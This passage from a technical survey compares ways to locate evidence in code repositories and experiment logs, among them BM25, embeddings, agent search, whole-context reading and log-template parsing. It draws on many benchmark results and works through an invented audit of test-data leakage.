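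*Agent Retrieval Bench* includes 101 queries that each consist of a test command and its failure output. The search must find the source file that caused the failure, and the test file named in the output doesn't count. The table shows recall in the first 20 files for these queries and for a second task described below.

| Method | Failure output to cause (101 queries) | One edit to other affected files (58 queries) |
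|---|---|---|
| RepoMap | 83.7% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 79.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 50.5% | 71.1% |
| Word matching with bonuses for paths and names | 69.6% | 58.8% |
| BM25 | 49.3% | 49.9% |

RepoMap ranks files without embeddings, using their paths, the names they define and the references between them, so it can get from a visible test to the code being tested. In one case from Gin, a web framework written in Go, the output shows that `debug_test.go` uses an undefined name, `runtimeVersion`. Searching for that name can't find `debug.go`, where the fix belongs, because the name isn't defined there yet, but the similar file names are a strong hint that it's the right file.

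These results may not hold for other projects. Of the 101 queries, 82 come from Gin and the Python library Click, and a quirk of either project could explain much of the gap between methods.

### Issues that name no code

Caumartin and Melo tested how much a search depends on names in the query. They had a language model split each bug report into parts, including a short explanation of the bug, the identifiers mentioned in the report and any code snippets. They used different combinations of these parts as BM25 queries. The table gives the hit rates at 1 and 10 on SWE-bench Lite and on Long Code Arena, which has 50 tasks each in Python, Java and Kotlin.

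| Query | Lite, first file | Lite, first 10 | Long Code Arena, first file | Long Code Arena, first 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 40.0% | 75.3% | 32.0% | 71.3% |
| Explanation only | 37.0% | 75.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% |
| Identifiers and snippets | 47.0% | 73.3% | 44.7% | 68.7% |
| Both | 47.6% | 85.3% | 44.0% | 81.3% |

The explanation alone was the worst query for ranking a right file first, but it found one in the top ten slightly more often than the identifiers and snippets did. Combining the explanation with the identifiers and snippets did much better than using either alone. An auditor who plans to read ten files should therefore put both a plain description and any likely names in the query, as the earlier results on adding names also suggest.

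An audit question usually resembles the explanation, since it comes from a sentence in a report. Searching with one may work less well than these figures suggest, because the explanations could still contain code names. The paper's example mentions the function `get_requirement` and the file `utils.py`.

Caumartin and Melo then let an agent run the search, open files and reorder the results. The best setup put a right file first for 72.7% of issues on SWE-bench Lite and 62.7% on Long Code Arena. The hit rate at 10 improved less, from 85.3% to at most 92.8% on Lite and from 81.3% to at most 87.8% on Long Code Arena. The agent mostly chose from BM25's candidates, so it was better at moving a right file up the list than at finding one BM25 had missed. It also received at most the first 512 tokens of each file after the copyright notice and imports. That may be enough to tell what a file is for,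 but the agent would miss a decisive line further down.

### Several files that matter together

In the 2023 baseline with a 27,000-token limit, BM25 retrieved some but not all of the gold files (those edited by the reference fix) for 11.5% of issues. The model then had only some of the files it needed, with no indication that others were missing. Partial retrieval can't happen when a fix edits only one file, as many SWE-bench fixes do, so the rate among multi-file issues is higher than 11.5%.

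Half the tasks in Long Code Arena involve two or more files, and the agent's results there show the effect. Its best hit rate at 10 was only 5 points lower than on SWE-bench Lite, but its mean average precision was 0.490, compared with 0.790 on SWE-bench Lite. Average precision for a task is the mean of the precision at each relevant file's rank, with a missing file counted as zero. If a task has two relevant files and the search ranks one first but misses the other, the hit rate is 1 and the average precision is 0.5.

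Multi-file tasks probably explain only part of the gap. Caumartin and Melo attribute the higher scores on SWE-bench to its richer bug reports, and Long Code Arena also covers more languages. Still, a system can have almost the same hit rate on both benchmarks but score much worse on Long Code Arena when the measure requires finding all the files.

### The right file but the wrong function

*RepoNav* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens after a search reaches the right file, using LocBench, a set of 560 Python issues with gold files and gold functions. An embedding index, with no agent, placed all the gold files in its top five results for 72.1% of issues, but all the gold functions in its top five for only 34.8%.

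Some of this drop is expected, because a fix usually touches more functions than files, and five functions are a much smaller part of a repository than five files. But agents also miss functions in files they have already reached. In the agents' records, these made up between 44% and 58% of missed functions, depending on the model. Chai and colleagues attribute this to premature anchoring, in which the agent settles on a prominent function before looking at its neighbors. In one case from yt-dlp, a video downloader, an agent opened the right file but stopped at the high-level functions, while the fix belonged in the small helper functions that these call.

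The proposed remedy, RepoNav, groups search results by file, lists a few other functions in each file and suggests checking them before answering. Across seven models, it raised accuracy on functions from 48.4% with ordinary snippets to 55.7%. Giving agents a command that lists a file's functions, without the new layout, raised accuracy to 50.9%. One model used about twice as many tokens with RepoNav. An auditor can get part of the benefit by running `grep -n "def "` on a Python file and checking each function it lists.

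Relevant lines are harder to find than relevant functions. In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, the median passage of labeled evidence is 27 lines long and makes up 4.7% of its file. With a budget of 8,000 characters for each method's top chunks, the best method covered 9.2% of the labeled lines on average.

### Effects elsewhere in the repository

A developer who changes one file often has to change others. *Agent Retrieval Bench* tests whether a search method can find those other files, given the first file, the edit and its purpose. In an example from clap, a Rust library for command-line programs, an edit to the parser also requires additions to the file that defines arguments and to a test file. The embeddings beat RepoMap on this test (second column of the earlier table), but even the best method left 29% of the affected files out of its first 20 results.

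Auditors face a similar task when they learn that the threshold came from the test data and must find every result that depends on it. A grep for the function that applies the threshold finds the code that calls it directly. It won't find a table that someone copied into the report from a saved results file, so the auditor also has to trace which runs wrote which files.

### Queries with nothing to find

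Sometimes a repository contains nothing relevant to a question. *Agent Retrieval Bench* has 50 real issues of this kind, which the maintainers traced to outside software, an external service or a user's mistake. In one, a user of the testing tool pytest reported a crash on Windows that came from a fault in Python itself, so no file in pytest needed fixing.

A ranked search might handle queries with no answer by returning nothing when its top result scores below a set threshold. The benchmark tested this with three search methods, choosing each threshold on some repositories and applying it to others. A query counted as a success if the search correctly returned nothing or returned a gold file in the first 20 results. The thresholds lowered the success rate from 49.9% to 29.4% for word matching with path bonuses, from 48.9% to 33.4% for an embedding model, and from 46.3% to 22.0% for BM25.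 BM25's threshold correctly rejected 98% of the queries with no answer, but it also rejected 81% of those that had one.

Thresholds seem to work on easier tests. The word-matching method rejected all 32 issues that were added to the benchmark with the wrong repository, but only 34% of the 50 real cases. An auditor can therefore use a low score to detect that they are searching the wrong project, but not to establish that the right project contains no evidence.

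### Agents and rankings miss different files

Agents that run their own searches also often miss the relevant files. OpenAI's Codex opened none of the gold files on 27.2% of 287 queries from *Agent Retrieval Bench* with GPT-5.4, and on 29.3% with GPT-5.5. A simpler agent with GPT-5.4-mini missed all the gold files on 35.2%.

The agent's misses only partly overlap with those of an embedding search. For 16.7% of the queries, the first 20 results from Qwen3-Embedding-8B included a gold file but Codex with GPT-5.4 never opened one. For 10.1% the reverse happened, and for 10.5% both failed. Running the agent and also reading the top 20 results would cut the share of queries with no gold file found from 27.2% to 10.5%. For an audit, that is a large gain for modest extra work, although finding one gold file doesn't mean finding them all.

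A small experiment suggests that agents miss files partly because they stop searching early. It tested Codex on 45 queries with different starting files. With no starting files, Codex reached a gold file on 51% of queries. With randomly chosen irrelevant files, it reached one on 73% and made more than twice as many tool calls. With files from a merged ranking, it reached one on 80% and made fewer calls than with the random files. Each case ran only once, so small differences mean little. If irrelevant files help this much, an auditor may find more by telling the agent to keep searching after its first answer.

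### Models that remember the repository

A model that learned a project's code during training may be able to predict where to look before it searches. If so, its localization scores on famous projects would be a poor guide to how well it searches private ones.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), experts showed models each SWE-bench Verified issue a little at a time, without the repository, and checked whether the answers contained details the models had not yet been shown. Every model gave such details, including the names of affected files, for more than 65% of issues, and recalled parts of the patch or its tests for more than 18%.

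A model can name the right file by guessing a sensible path, so a correct answer isn't always a sign of memorization. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, compared with up to 53% for files from outside it. The 53% figure suggests that much of the apparent memory is guesswork or general familiarity with such projects, though the gap is still large.

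To measure how much familiarity helps, Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories without changing how the programs behaved. They renamed files, classes and functions, changed the order of definitions, rewrote code near the fix and reworded the issue. The share of issues solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models, although the model with the largest drop was tested only on the 300 issues with the strongest signs of memorization. Renaming accounted for most of the decline. By itself, it lowered the solve rate of each of three models by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered it by at most 2.0.

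The agents also took more actions to find the code. In the two models whose actions the researchers broke down by type, more than 80% of the extra actions went to exploring the repository. On one Django issue, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same patch both times.

The earlier drop might have happened because the new names were worse. For example, the disguise could turn Django's `QuerySet` into `LedgerSuite`, which would mislead anyone. Chen and colleagues checked this on 110 issues created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise, and used only 8% more actions with it. This supports the idea that lost familiarity caused the drop. But 17.3% is only 19 issues, so the test could easily have missed a small effect of the names themselves.

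*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of contamination, and that Anthropic screens out problems that show signs of memorization. Newer repositories help, but a model may still have seen some of their content. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested three models on 580 repositories created after the models' stated training cutoffs and flagged between 68 and 82 of them as likely memorized. A test at its significance level would flag about 29 by chance, so the excess is real but moderate. It probably arises because new projects reuse older code and documentation.

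Memory may distort comparisons between search methods less than it distorts the scores themselves. *The Recall Trap* found that the benefit of one search setting was almost unrelated to a repository's popularity on GitHub, a rough proxy for how well a model might know it. But all the repositories were popular, so this check can't rule out an effect common to all of them. Results on the disguised repositories are a better guide for auditors of unpublished research code.

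### From bug reports to audit questions

Every SWE-bench issue has a visible failure, because Jimenez and colleagues kept only issues with a test that failed before the fix and passed afterward. In the invented audit, the tuning script runs, the project's tests pass and the reported accuracy looks good despite the fault, so an auditor has no error message to search for.

Even a visible symptom can lead a search to the wrong code. Chai and colleagues describe an issue in docling, a document converter, where the symptom appeared in the Markdown output but the bug was in the code that reads Word files. Ordinary snippet search kept the agent near the code that writes Markdown, which shared words with the issue. An audit question based on a report has a similar weakness, since it uses the words of the finished claim and the evidence may lie several steps earlier.

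Benchmarks built from fixes also contain only faults that somebody found, so they leave out faults that nobody noticed or that somebody took care to hide. Those faults are probably harder to find, so an auditor should expect lower recall than the published figures, even with the same search tool.

Using edited files as labels can leave out useful files that the fix didn't change. A configuration file or log may prove that a claim is false, as in the `holdout_b` case, but a search that finds it gets no credit because the file needed no edit. An agent may also learn everything it needs from a file that calls the faulty function, but the benchmark records a miss because the fix edited a different file. *Agent Retrieval Bench* also uses edited files for many of its labels and acknowledges that other useful files may be unlabeled.

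Some newer benchmarks label what a reader needs instead. *ContextBench* labels the code experts judged necessary, and found that agents with more elaborate software didn't necessarily find more of it. *The Missing Complement* (2026) labels the code an agent needs for its next decision, given what it has already read, and accepts alternatives when either of two files would do. This is closer to an auditor's position halfway through a search. In a pilot with 21 such situations, code the agent had already read filled 53.3% of the first ten results when the query included the agent's current notes, compared with 18.1% when the query was only the issue. An auditor who searches with a summary of the findings so far should therefore remove passages already read from the results so that they don't crowd out new evidence.

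## Reading the whole repository or log instead of searching it

If a repository or log fits into a model's context window, the auditor can paste it all in and ask the question directly. Then no ranking step can drop the decisive file, and the auditor doesn't have to guess what the team called its test data. In the `holdout_b` case, the model would have the report, the script and the log entry in its input, so it could follow the name from the script to the log even though the name isn't in the question.

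The model still has to find the right lines and judge them correctly, and a long input makes both harder. Reading everything also leaves no record of which lines the model considered. Unlike an empty grep result, a model's report that nothing used the test data proves little, because the model may have missed a line that did.

### What fits in a context window

*Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 98% of GitHub repositories fit into 2 million tokens, the limit of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The larger projects used in benchmarks often don't fit. Only 21.2% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified come with a repository that does.

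Jiang and colleagues raised this to 85.0% by removing comments, tests and every file not written in Python. For repositories that were still too large, the model ranked files using only the issue and the directory listing, and a program added files in that order until the context window was full. The selected files had a recall of 98.8% for the files that needed editing.

That works very well for fixing bugs, but it would delete the invented run log, because a log isn't a Python file. Any filter like this is a kind of search and can lose evidence in the same way. An auditor who has to shorten a repository should first remove material that is very unlikely to matter, such as images and unmodified copies of outside libraries.

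Logs can also be too long for a model's context window. If the invented log's 40,000 lines average seven or eight tokens each, it has about 300,000 tokens. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists windows of 200,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 400,000 for GPT-5 and 1 million for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's figure includes space for output, and *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) puts the model's input limit at 272,000. Of the three, only Gemini 2.5 Pro could read the whole log at once.

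### The cost of one full reading and of twenty short ones

Reading everything can take fewer tokens than searching. Suppose an agent starts with 4,000 tokens of instructions and makes twenty targeted reads of the log, each adding 2,000 tokens of commands and output. It sees only 44,000 tokens of new text. But each call resends the conversation so far, so over 21 calls the model processes

$$21\times 4{,}000+2{,}000\times(1+2+\dots+20)=504{,}000\ \text{tokens}$$

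A single reading of the full log takes 300,000.

Caching changes the comparison because a provider can store the model's work on a prompt and charge less when the next prompt begins with the same text. Jiang and colleagues estimate that reusing cached text costs about a quarter of the original price. The table applies that discount to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2025 list prices and excludes the cost of the model's answers. Google charged $1.25 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $2.50 for longer ones, so the whole log costs twice as much per token as the short reads.

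| Method | First question | Each later question about the same log |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log, no caching | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| Whole log, with caching | $0.75 | $0.19 |
| Twenty reads, no caching | $0.63 | $0.63 |
| Twenty reads, with caching | $0.20 | $0.20 |

With caching, answering one question with twenty reads costs about a quarter as much as with a full reading. Each later question costs almost the same with either method, so the full reading becomes cheaper in total only after about 50 questions. Without the higher price for long prompts, the full reading would be cheaper in total from the third question, or from the fifth if cached text cost a tenth of the original price.

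Caches expire, and a change near the start of a prompt invalidates everything cached after it. This limits the savings for developers, whose code changes constantly. A finished log doesn't change, so an auditor can ask a list of questions one after another and pay full price for the log only once.

Costs are higher for whole repositories. Jiang and colleagues paid an average of $2.60 per issue to have a model read the repository, compared with $0.87 for an agent that explored it and $0.25 for a fixed search procedure. They estimate that caching would reduce the $2.60 to about $0.73.

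### Giving a model the repository in place of an agent's search

For that money, Jiang and colleagues got slightly better results than with search. They put the shortened repository and the issue into one prompt and had the model restate the relevant code, reason step by step and write a patch. They compared this with Agentless, a fixed procedure that locates code and then repairs it, and with CodeAct, an agent that explores the repository using tools. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues each method solved.

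| Method | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Whole repository in the prompt | 38.0% | 50.8% |
| Agentless, adapted to Gemini | 32.0% | 47.8% |
| CodeAct | 18.8% | 46.4% |

The comparison with CodeAct isn't quite fair, because the other two methods generated eight patches per issue and used tests and a majority vote to choose one, while CodeAct generated only one. Without that selection step, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32% of a sample of 100 issues when given the whole repository. The choice of model mattered more than the method, since CodeAct reached 58.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was better at programming.

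Jiang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to list the files relevant to each of the 500 issues and counted how often it failed to name the right file after reading everything. This result is more useful for auditors.

| Method | Errors with 3 files | Errors with 6 files | Errors with 10 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless, using prompts and embeddings | 135 | 88 | 66 |
| Whole repository, one answer | 112 | 75 | 56 |
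| Whole repository, eight answers pooled | 100 | 62 | 47 |

Reading everything reduced the errors, but even with ten files and eight pooled answers, the model got about 9% of issues wrong. The right file was almost always in its input. Pooling helped at every list length, so an auditor who relies on long-context reading should ask the same question several times and check every file that any answer names.

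The order of the files may also matter. In prompts of a million tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32 of 100 issues when the files to edit came first, 28 when they were in random places and 26 when they came last. Deleting comments and documentation strings shortened the average input from about 2 million tokens to 1.4 million and raised the number solved from 27 to 32. These differences are small for 100 issues. Deleting comments is also unsuitable for an audit, since a comment can be evidence.

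### When retrieval does better on code

Tao and colleagues conclude in their survey that long-context models can be enough for small repositories, while retrieval does better on large or complex ones. They rely mainly on a 2025 study by Peng, Wang and Fried, which found that long-context models matched or beat retrieval on small, well-structured repositories. Tao and colleagues don't name the models or say how large a repository has to be before retrieval does better, so auditors have no threshold to apply.

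Few studies directly compare reading a whole repository with searching it on questions about code. In *CoReQA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) turned GitHub issues into 1,563 questions about 176 repositories. Only 44 were suitable for testing with the whole repository, and the researchers gave these to Gemini 1.5, whose context limit they give as 10 million tokens. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

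| Material given to the model | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the repository | 5.81 | 4.86 |
| Ten chunks found by BM25 | 5.86 | 5.16 |
| The whole repository | 5.94 | 5.45 |

Reading the whole repository scored higher than searching it, but the differences in accuracy are far too small to mean much. When the same grader scored an answer five times, the scores typically varied by about 0.55. The model also did almost as well without seeing any code, so the questions barely test how well it reads a repository. The gain in completeness is larger and fits the idea that search leaves things out.

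*Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan et al., 2026) cites this work as showing that models answer poorly when given an entire codebase. The scores in that work were mediocre, but no worse than with BM25. The experiments in *Beyond Code Snippets* compared two kinds of retrieval and didn't test whole-repository reading. They used 482 questions about 49 Java projects, drawn from a collection whose median repository takes up 110 megabytes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.66 out of 10 with an embedding search over files and 6.12 with a graph of the links between classes and methods, such as which method calls which. Claude's memory of its training data also affected these results. Without retrieval, it averaged 6.59 on questions posted before the end of its training data and 5.44 on later ones.

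*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) also compared two ways of searching, using four language models and SWE-QA, a set of questions about whole Python repositories. Agents with an embedding index answered 65.2% correctly. In the other design, a second agent explored with grep and similar tools and returned only a condensed result to the main agent, and accuracy was 46.2%. Retrieval did better than this particular kind of agent, but the result doesn't show how either would compare with reading the whole repository.

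### Length lowers performance even without distraction

Long inputs usually contain irrelevant text that can distract a model, and the relevant lines may be hard to find. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether length hurts performance even without these two problems. They split short arithmetic, general knowledge and programming tasks into the evidence and the question, then put filler between the two so that the input grew but the task stayed the same.

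They first asked the models to repeat the evidence and the question exactly, to check that the models could still find the evidence. When essays padded the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy on these problems still fell by 24.2%.

To rule out distraction, they replaced the essays with blank spaces, and performance still dropped. The spaces also moved the evidence further from the question, so they next put all the spaces before the evidence and kept the evidence next to the question. With 30,000 spaces, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B.

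In the last test, they masked the filler, changing the model's calculations so that the filler couldn't influence the answer. The model used only the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but the positions of the evidence and the question were now 30,000 tokens apart.

| Task | Llama, short | Llama, masked filler | Mistral, short | Mistral, masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
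| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| General knowledge | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Writing code | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Du and colleagues suspect that the models are biased toward the distances they saw most often in training. If so, the effect should be weaker in models with more training on long texts, and their results for larger models are consistent with this. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost at most 7.0 percentage points on any task. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 3.9 and improved on mathematics. (Their figures for Claude are identical on two unrelated tasks, probably because of a copying error.) These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones. But the invented log is ten times as long as the longest input in these tests.

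Du and colleagues propose a remedy that is easy to use in an audit. The model first copies out the relevant evidence, then answers in a new session that contains only the copied text and the question. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a standard long-context test. An auditor could ask for every line about data files, with line numbers, and then have a new session judge the claim from those lines. This protects the judgment from the effects of a long input, but anything the model fails to copy is lost, just as if a search had missed it.

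### Agent histories of up to 4 million tokens

Logs and traces differ from the essays and code in these tests because programs write most of the text and repeat the same format. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models read such text, using a game in which an agent must identify a hidden Pokémon, a character from a video game series. In each round, the agent asks a tool for characters with certain attributes, makes a guess, and learns which attributes were right and whether each number was too high or too low. A program played the game and recorded everything, and the researchers cut the records to lengths from 32,000 to 4 million tokens.

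The questions about these histories are of eight kinds. Some are about the tool's output, such as whether a character appears in the results of two given rounds. Others are about the game's feedback, such as which round contained the highest value. The last kind asks for the item that satisfies the conditions, which can depend on the entire history. Because a program generated the records, it can check the answer to each question exactly.

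Fang and colleagues then compared direct reading with retrieval, using the same model throughout: Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from 2025. The standard retrieval system gave the model the five most relevant chunks. Three memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS) stored processed versions of the history and searched those. At most history lengths, the model did better when it read the history directly. MemoryOS was slightly ahead at 32,000 tokens but got worse quickly as the histories grew. Standard retrieval was more stable, but its scores leveled off well below those of direct reading.

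They offer two explanations. The first is that these systems are designed for ordinary prose, while tool output consists of structured lists, so they extract the wrong details or only some of the conditions. The second is that summaries and selected chunks leave things out, and in this game any omitted condition can change the answer. An audit has the same problem when it must show that no step read the test file. A memory system might summarize 500 rounds of data loading as "the agent loaded the data", omitting the file names the auditor needs.

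However, all the retrieval systems used their default settings, and five chunks can't contain the evidence for a count over hundreds of rounds. Fang and colleagues also didn't test an agent with grep or a programming language, which could count matches exactly. The results are good evidence against auditing a trace from a small fixed number of chunks or a summary, but they don't show that reading the whole trace is better than every kind of search.

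Direct reading also worked poorly on long histories. At 1 million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below 40 out of 100, GPT-4.1 scored below 30, and the open-weight models scored close to zero. Only Grok 4.1 stayed above 50, and it did so even at 2 million tokens.

Total length explains only part of the difficulty. Fang and colleagues also measured how many tokens a model must read to gather the evidence for one question, and they varied this number by changing what the tool returned. In the concise format, the tool returned only the characters that met every condition, so a history of a given length had many short rounds. In the verbose format, it returned a separate full list for each condition, so the rounds were fewer and much longer. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy on histories of 128,000 tokens.

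| Format | Subject of the question | Tokens needed to gather the evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | Game's feedback | 536 | 68.2% |
| Concise | Game's feedback | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | Tool output | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | Tool output | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy fell as the evidence became more spread out, although every history was equally long. The questions also differ in other ways, so four averages can't prove that the spread caused the drop. Still, an auditor can expect more trouble with a question that requires comparing entries across a dense block of output than with one that can be answered from a single line.

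Familiar names also helped the models. In a second version, the researchers replaced every name and attribute with a code such as `Item_84`. On shorter histories with real names, GPT-4.1 identified the final item about 30% to 40% of the time. With codes, nearly every model scored close to zero on this task. A private repository full of names like `holdout_b` is closer to the coded version.

Current models would probably score higher on all of these tests, since the newest ones Fang and colleagues tested came out in late 2025. Their reason for expecting summaries to fail is less likely to go out of date, because a better model can't recover a file name that its memory system has discarded.

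### Reading piece by piece through code

A model can read a whole repository or log without having all of it in one prompt. In the recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues, a program stores the long text as a Python variable outside the model's context window. The model first sees only the question and basic facts about the text, such as its length and first few words. It then writes code to look at parts of the text, and this code can call a language model on each part and save the answers. The program shows the model only a shortened version of anything the code prints, so the model's context stays small.

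For the invented log, the code might look like this:

```
for start in range(0, 40000, 500):
    part = log_lines[start : start + 520]
    notes.append(ask_model("Which file does each data split refer to?", part))
```

The loop makes 80 calls, each with 520 lines. The 20-line overlap keeps short entries from being cut in half at a boundary. At about 4,000 tokens per call, the loop processes about 320,000 tokens, roughly as many as one full reading. But each call is short, and a cheaper model can do the work. At GPT-5 mini's 2025 list price of $0.25 per million input tokens, the whole loop would cost about 8 cents.

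Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5 mini for the calls on parts of the input. They used four tests. The first consists of multiple-choice questions about code repositories of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens. The second requires combining information from several web documents. The third, OOLONG, requires classifying nearly every entry in a list and combining the results. The fourth, OOLONG-Pairs, requires finding all pairs of entries that meet a condition, and is scored by F1.

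| Method | Code questions (23,000–4.2 million tokens) | Web documents (6–11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reading directly | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 with repeated summarizing | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 with code, no calls on parts | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5 with code and calls on parts | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
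| Claude Code with the text in a file | 62.0 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 6.5 |

Direct reading did badly in the first two columns partly because many inputs were too long for GPT-5. On the code questions, the methods that kept the text outside the prompt scored within a few points of each other. One of these was Claude Code, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from about the same time as GPT-5. So for ordinary questions about code, an agent that can search files does about as well as the more elaborate method.

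The last two columns are a fairer test of direct reading, because those inputs fit easily into GPT-5's context window. They also show that the amount of text matters less than how much of it the answer depends on. Zhang and colleagues report that leading models can reliably find a single fact in more than a million tokens. But GPT-5 scored only 44.0 when the answer depended on almost every line of a 131,000-token text, and almost zero when it had to compare pairs of entries in a text a quarter as long.

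Audit questions differ in the same way. An auditor may well find the one line that explains `holdout_b` by reading the text directly. But an auditor should use a loop to show that nothing read the test file, or to compare all the numbers in a report with all the results in a log, even when the log fits in the context window.

However, the model decides what code to write and may not read everything. On the web documents, it often guessed which parts to examine. Without model calls on parts of the text, Qwen3-Coder fell back on keyword rules for OOLONG. Both shortcuts bring back the risk of searching for the wrong word. Mistakes in the code also matter. Qwen3-Coder made many, and its score on the code questions fell from 66.0 without such calls to 44.0 when Zhang and colleagues allowed three levels of nested calls. Costs vary widely because some runs go on for a long time without finding an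 answer.

Evidence can also be lost between the model that reads a part and the model that writes the conclusion. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues traced 41.8% of the failures in their two-agent design to the handover between the agents. These failures usually ended in a fluent, confident and wrong answer. An auditor can reduce both risks by writing the loop instead of leaving it to the model, and by asking for exact quotations with line numbers instead of summaries. A short program can then confirm that all 80 parts got an answer and that every quoted line is in the log.

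## Searching experiment logs and agent traces

A repository describes what a program can do, while a log or trace records what happened, in order. Most search tools, including BM25, embeddings and grep, match a line by its content and not its place in that order, so they treat a line at the start of a run the same as an identical line at the end.

The order of log entries can change an audit's conclusion. Suppose one entry shows `data/test.csv` being opened and another reads `threshold fixed at 0.41`. If the threshold entry comes first, the team may have used the test data only for its final evaluation, but if it comes second, the test data could have influenced the threshold. The auditor therefore needs line numbers or timestamps with every match. When several runs write to the same log, the auditor also needs to know which run each line belongs to.

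The entry that causes a failure can look ordinary and come long before the failure. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated offices in which several language-model agents pass work to one another. In one simulation, a finance manager says in a meeting that an 18% discount seems reasonable, but the pricing committee hasn't approved it. The agents then summarize the meeting, update the customer database, prepare a forecast and email the customer. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. The error most often began in a database field that offered only four values for the discount's status. An entry that sets a status field is routine, and a search for the false email's wording might miss it.

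A later step can also undo an error. In 60 of the 96 cases where wrong information appeared during a handoff, the agents stopped it before it reached the customer. An auditor who finds a faulty entry therefore has to keep reading to learn whether the error persisted.

### Grouping repeated lines into templates

Logs are repetitive because a program prints the same sentence many times with different values. A log parser separates the fixed text, called the template, from the values, called variables. For example, `klogd startup succeeded` and `syslogd startup succeeded` share the template `<*> startup succeeded`. Drain, a common parser, sorts lines with a tree whose levels correspond to word positions. It compares each new line with the templates it has already found and assigns the line to one that is similar enough.

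Reducing a log to its templates can make it much shorter. In *LogCopilot*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with a log from HDFS, a system that stores files across many computers. It had 11.2 million lines but only 46 templates. Another log, from a simulated railway ticket service, had 1.6 million lines and 180 templates. An auditor can read 180 templates in a few minutes and notice rare ones that would be easy to miss in the full log.

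But the decisive evidence may be in the values that a template leaves out. The entries `holdout_a -> data/validation.csv` and `holdout_b -> data/test.csv` would both become `<*> -> <*>`. The auditor can learn from that template that the log records which file each name refers to, but still has to list the values to see which files those are.

*LLMLogAnalyzer* (Cai, Ryan and Karie, 2025) describes a log chatbot built around Drain. The program labels each line with its template number, and also splits the raw log into chunks of 1,024 tokens and embeds them. When a user asks about the log, a language model chooses whether to read all the events, the lines with certain keywords, the lines with certain template numbers, or the two chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question.

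The embedding option would work poorly on the invented log. Two chunks would cover less than 1% of its 300,000 tokens. Each chunk would hold about 130 lines, nearly all training losses, so one entry about a data file would hardly affect the chunk's vector. Embedding the templates would avoid this problem, because the 38,000 loss lines would be reduced to a single template.

Cai and colleagues report that LLMLogAnalyzer scores 39% to 68% higher than general chatbots such as ChatGPT. However, their table of averages over four logs repeats the results for one of them, the Apache web server log. Averaging the four logs' separate tables gives LLMLogAnalyzer 0.42 and ChatGPT 0.18 on questions about filtering and searching. The score measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so it doesn't show how often either program found the right lines.

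### Turning a question into a log query

LogCopilot searches logs by template. A language model writes a short description of each template, variable and common sequence of templates, and the program embeds these descriptions. When a user asks a question, the program retrieves the templates with the closest descriptions. The model then writes a query in LogQL, the query language of the log database Grafana Loki, and the database runs it on the full log. If the query fails, the error message is passed back to the model, which can retry up to three times.

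For the invented audit, a useful query would be:

```
sum by (file) (count_over_time(
  {job="tune"} |= " -> data/" | regexp "-> (?P<file>\\S+)" [7d]))
```

The braces select the log of the tuning job, and `|=` keeps the lines that contain the given text. The `regexp` part copies the file name from each line, and the rest counts the lines for each file over seven days. The result would include `data/test.csv` even if the auditor had never heard of `holdout_b`. Unlike a ranked search, the query covers every line in the selected log and period. But it would miss a run from eight days ago, or one stored under another job name.

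Xie and colleagues tested LogCopilot on 400 questions about four logs. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, it answered 76.8% correctly. GPT-4o answered 31.8% correctly when given five similar questions with their queries but no descriptions of the log. Descriptions also worked better than templates alone. On HDFS, accuracy was 85% with descriptions and 66% without.

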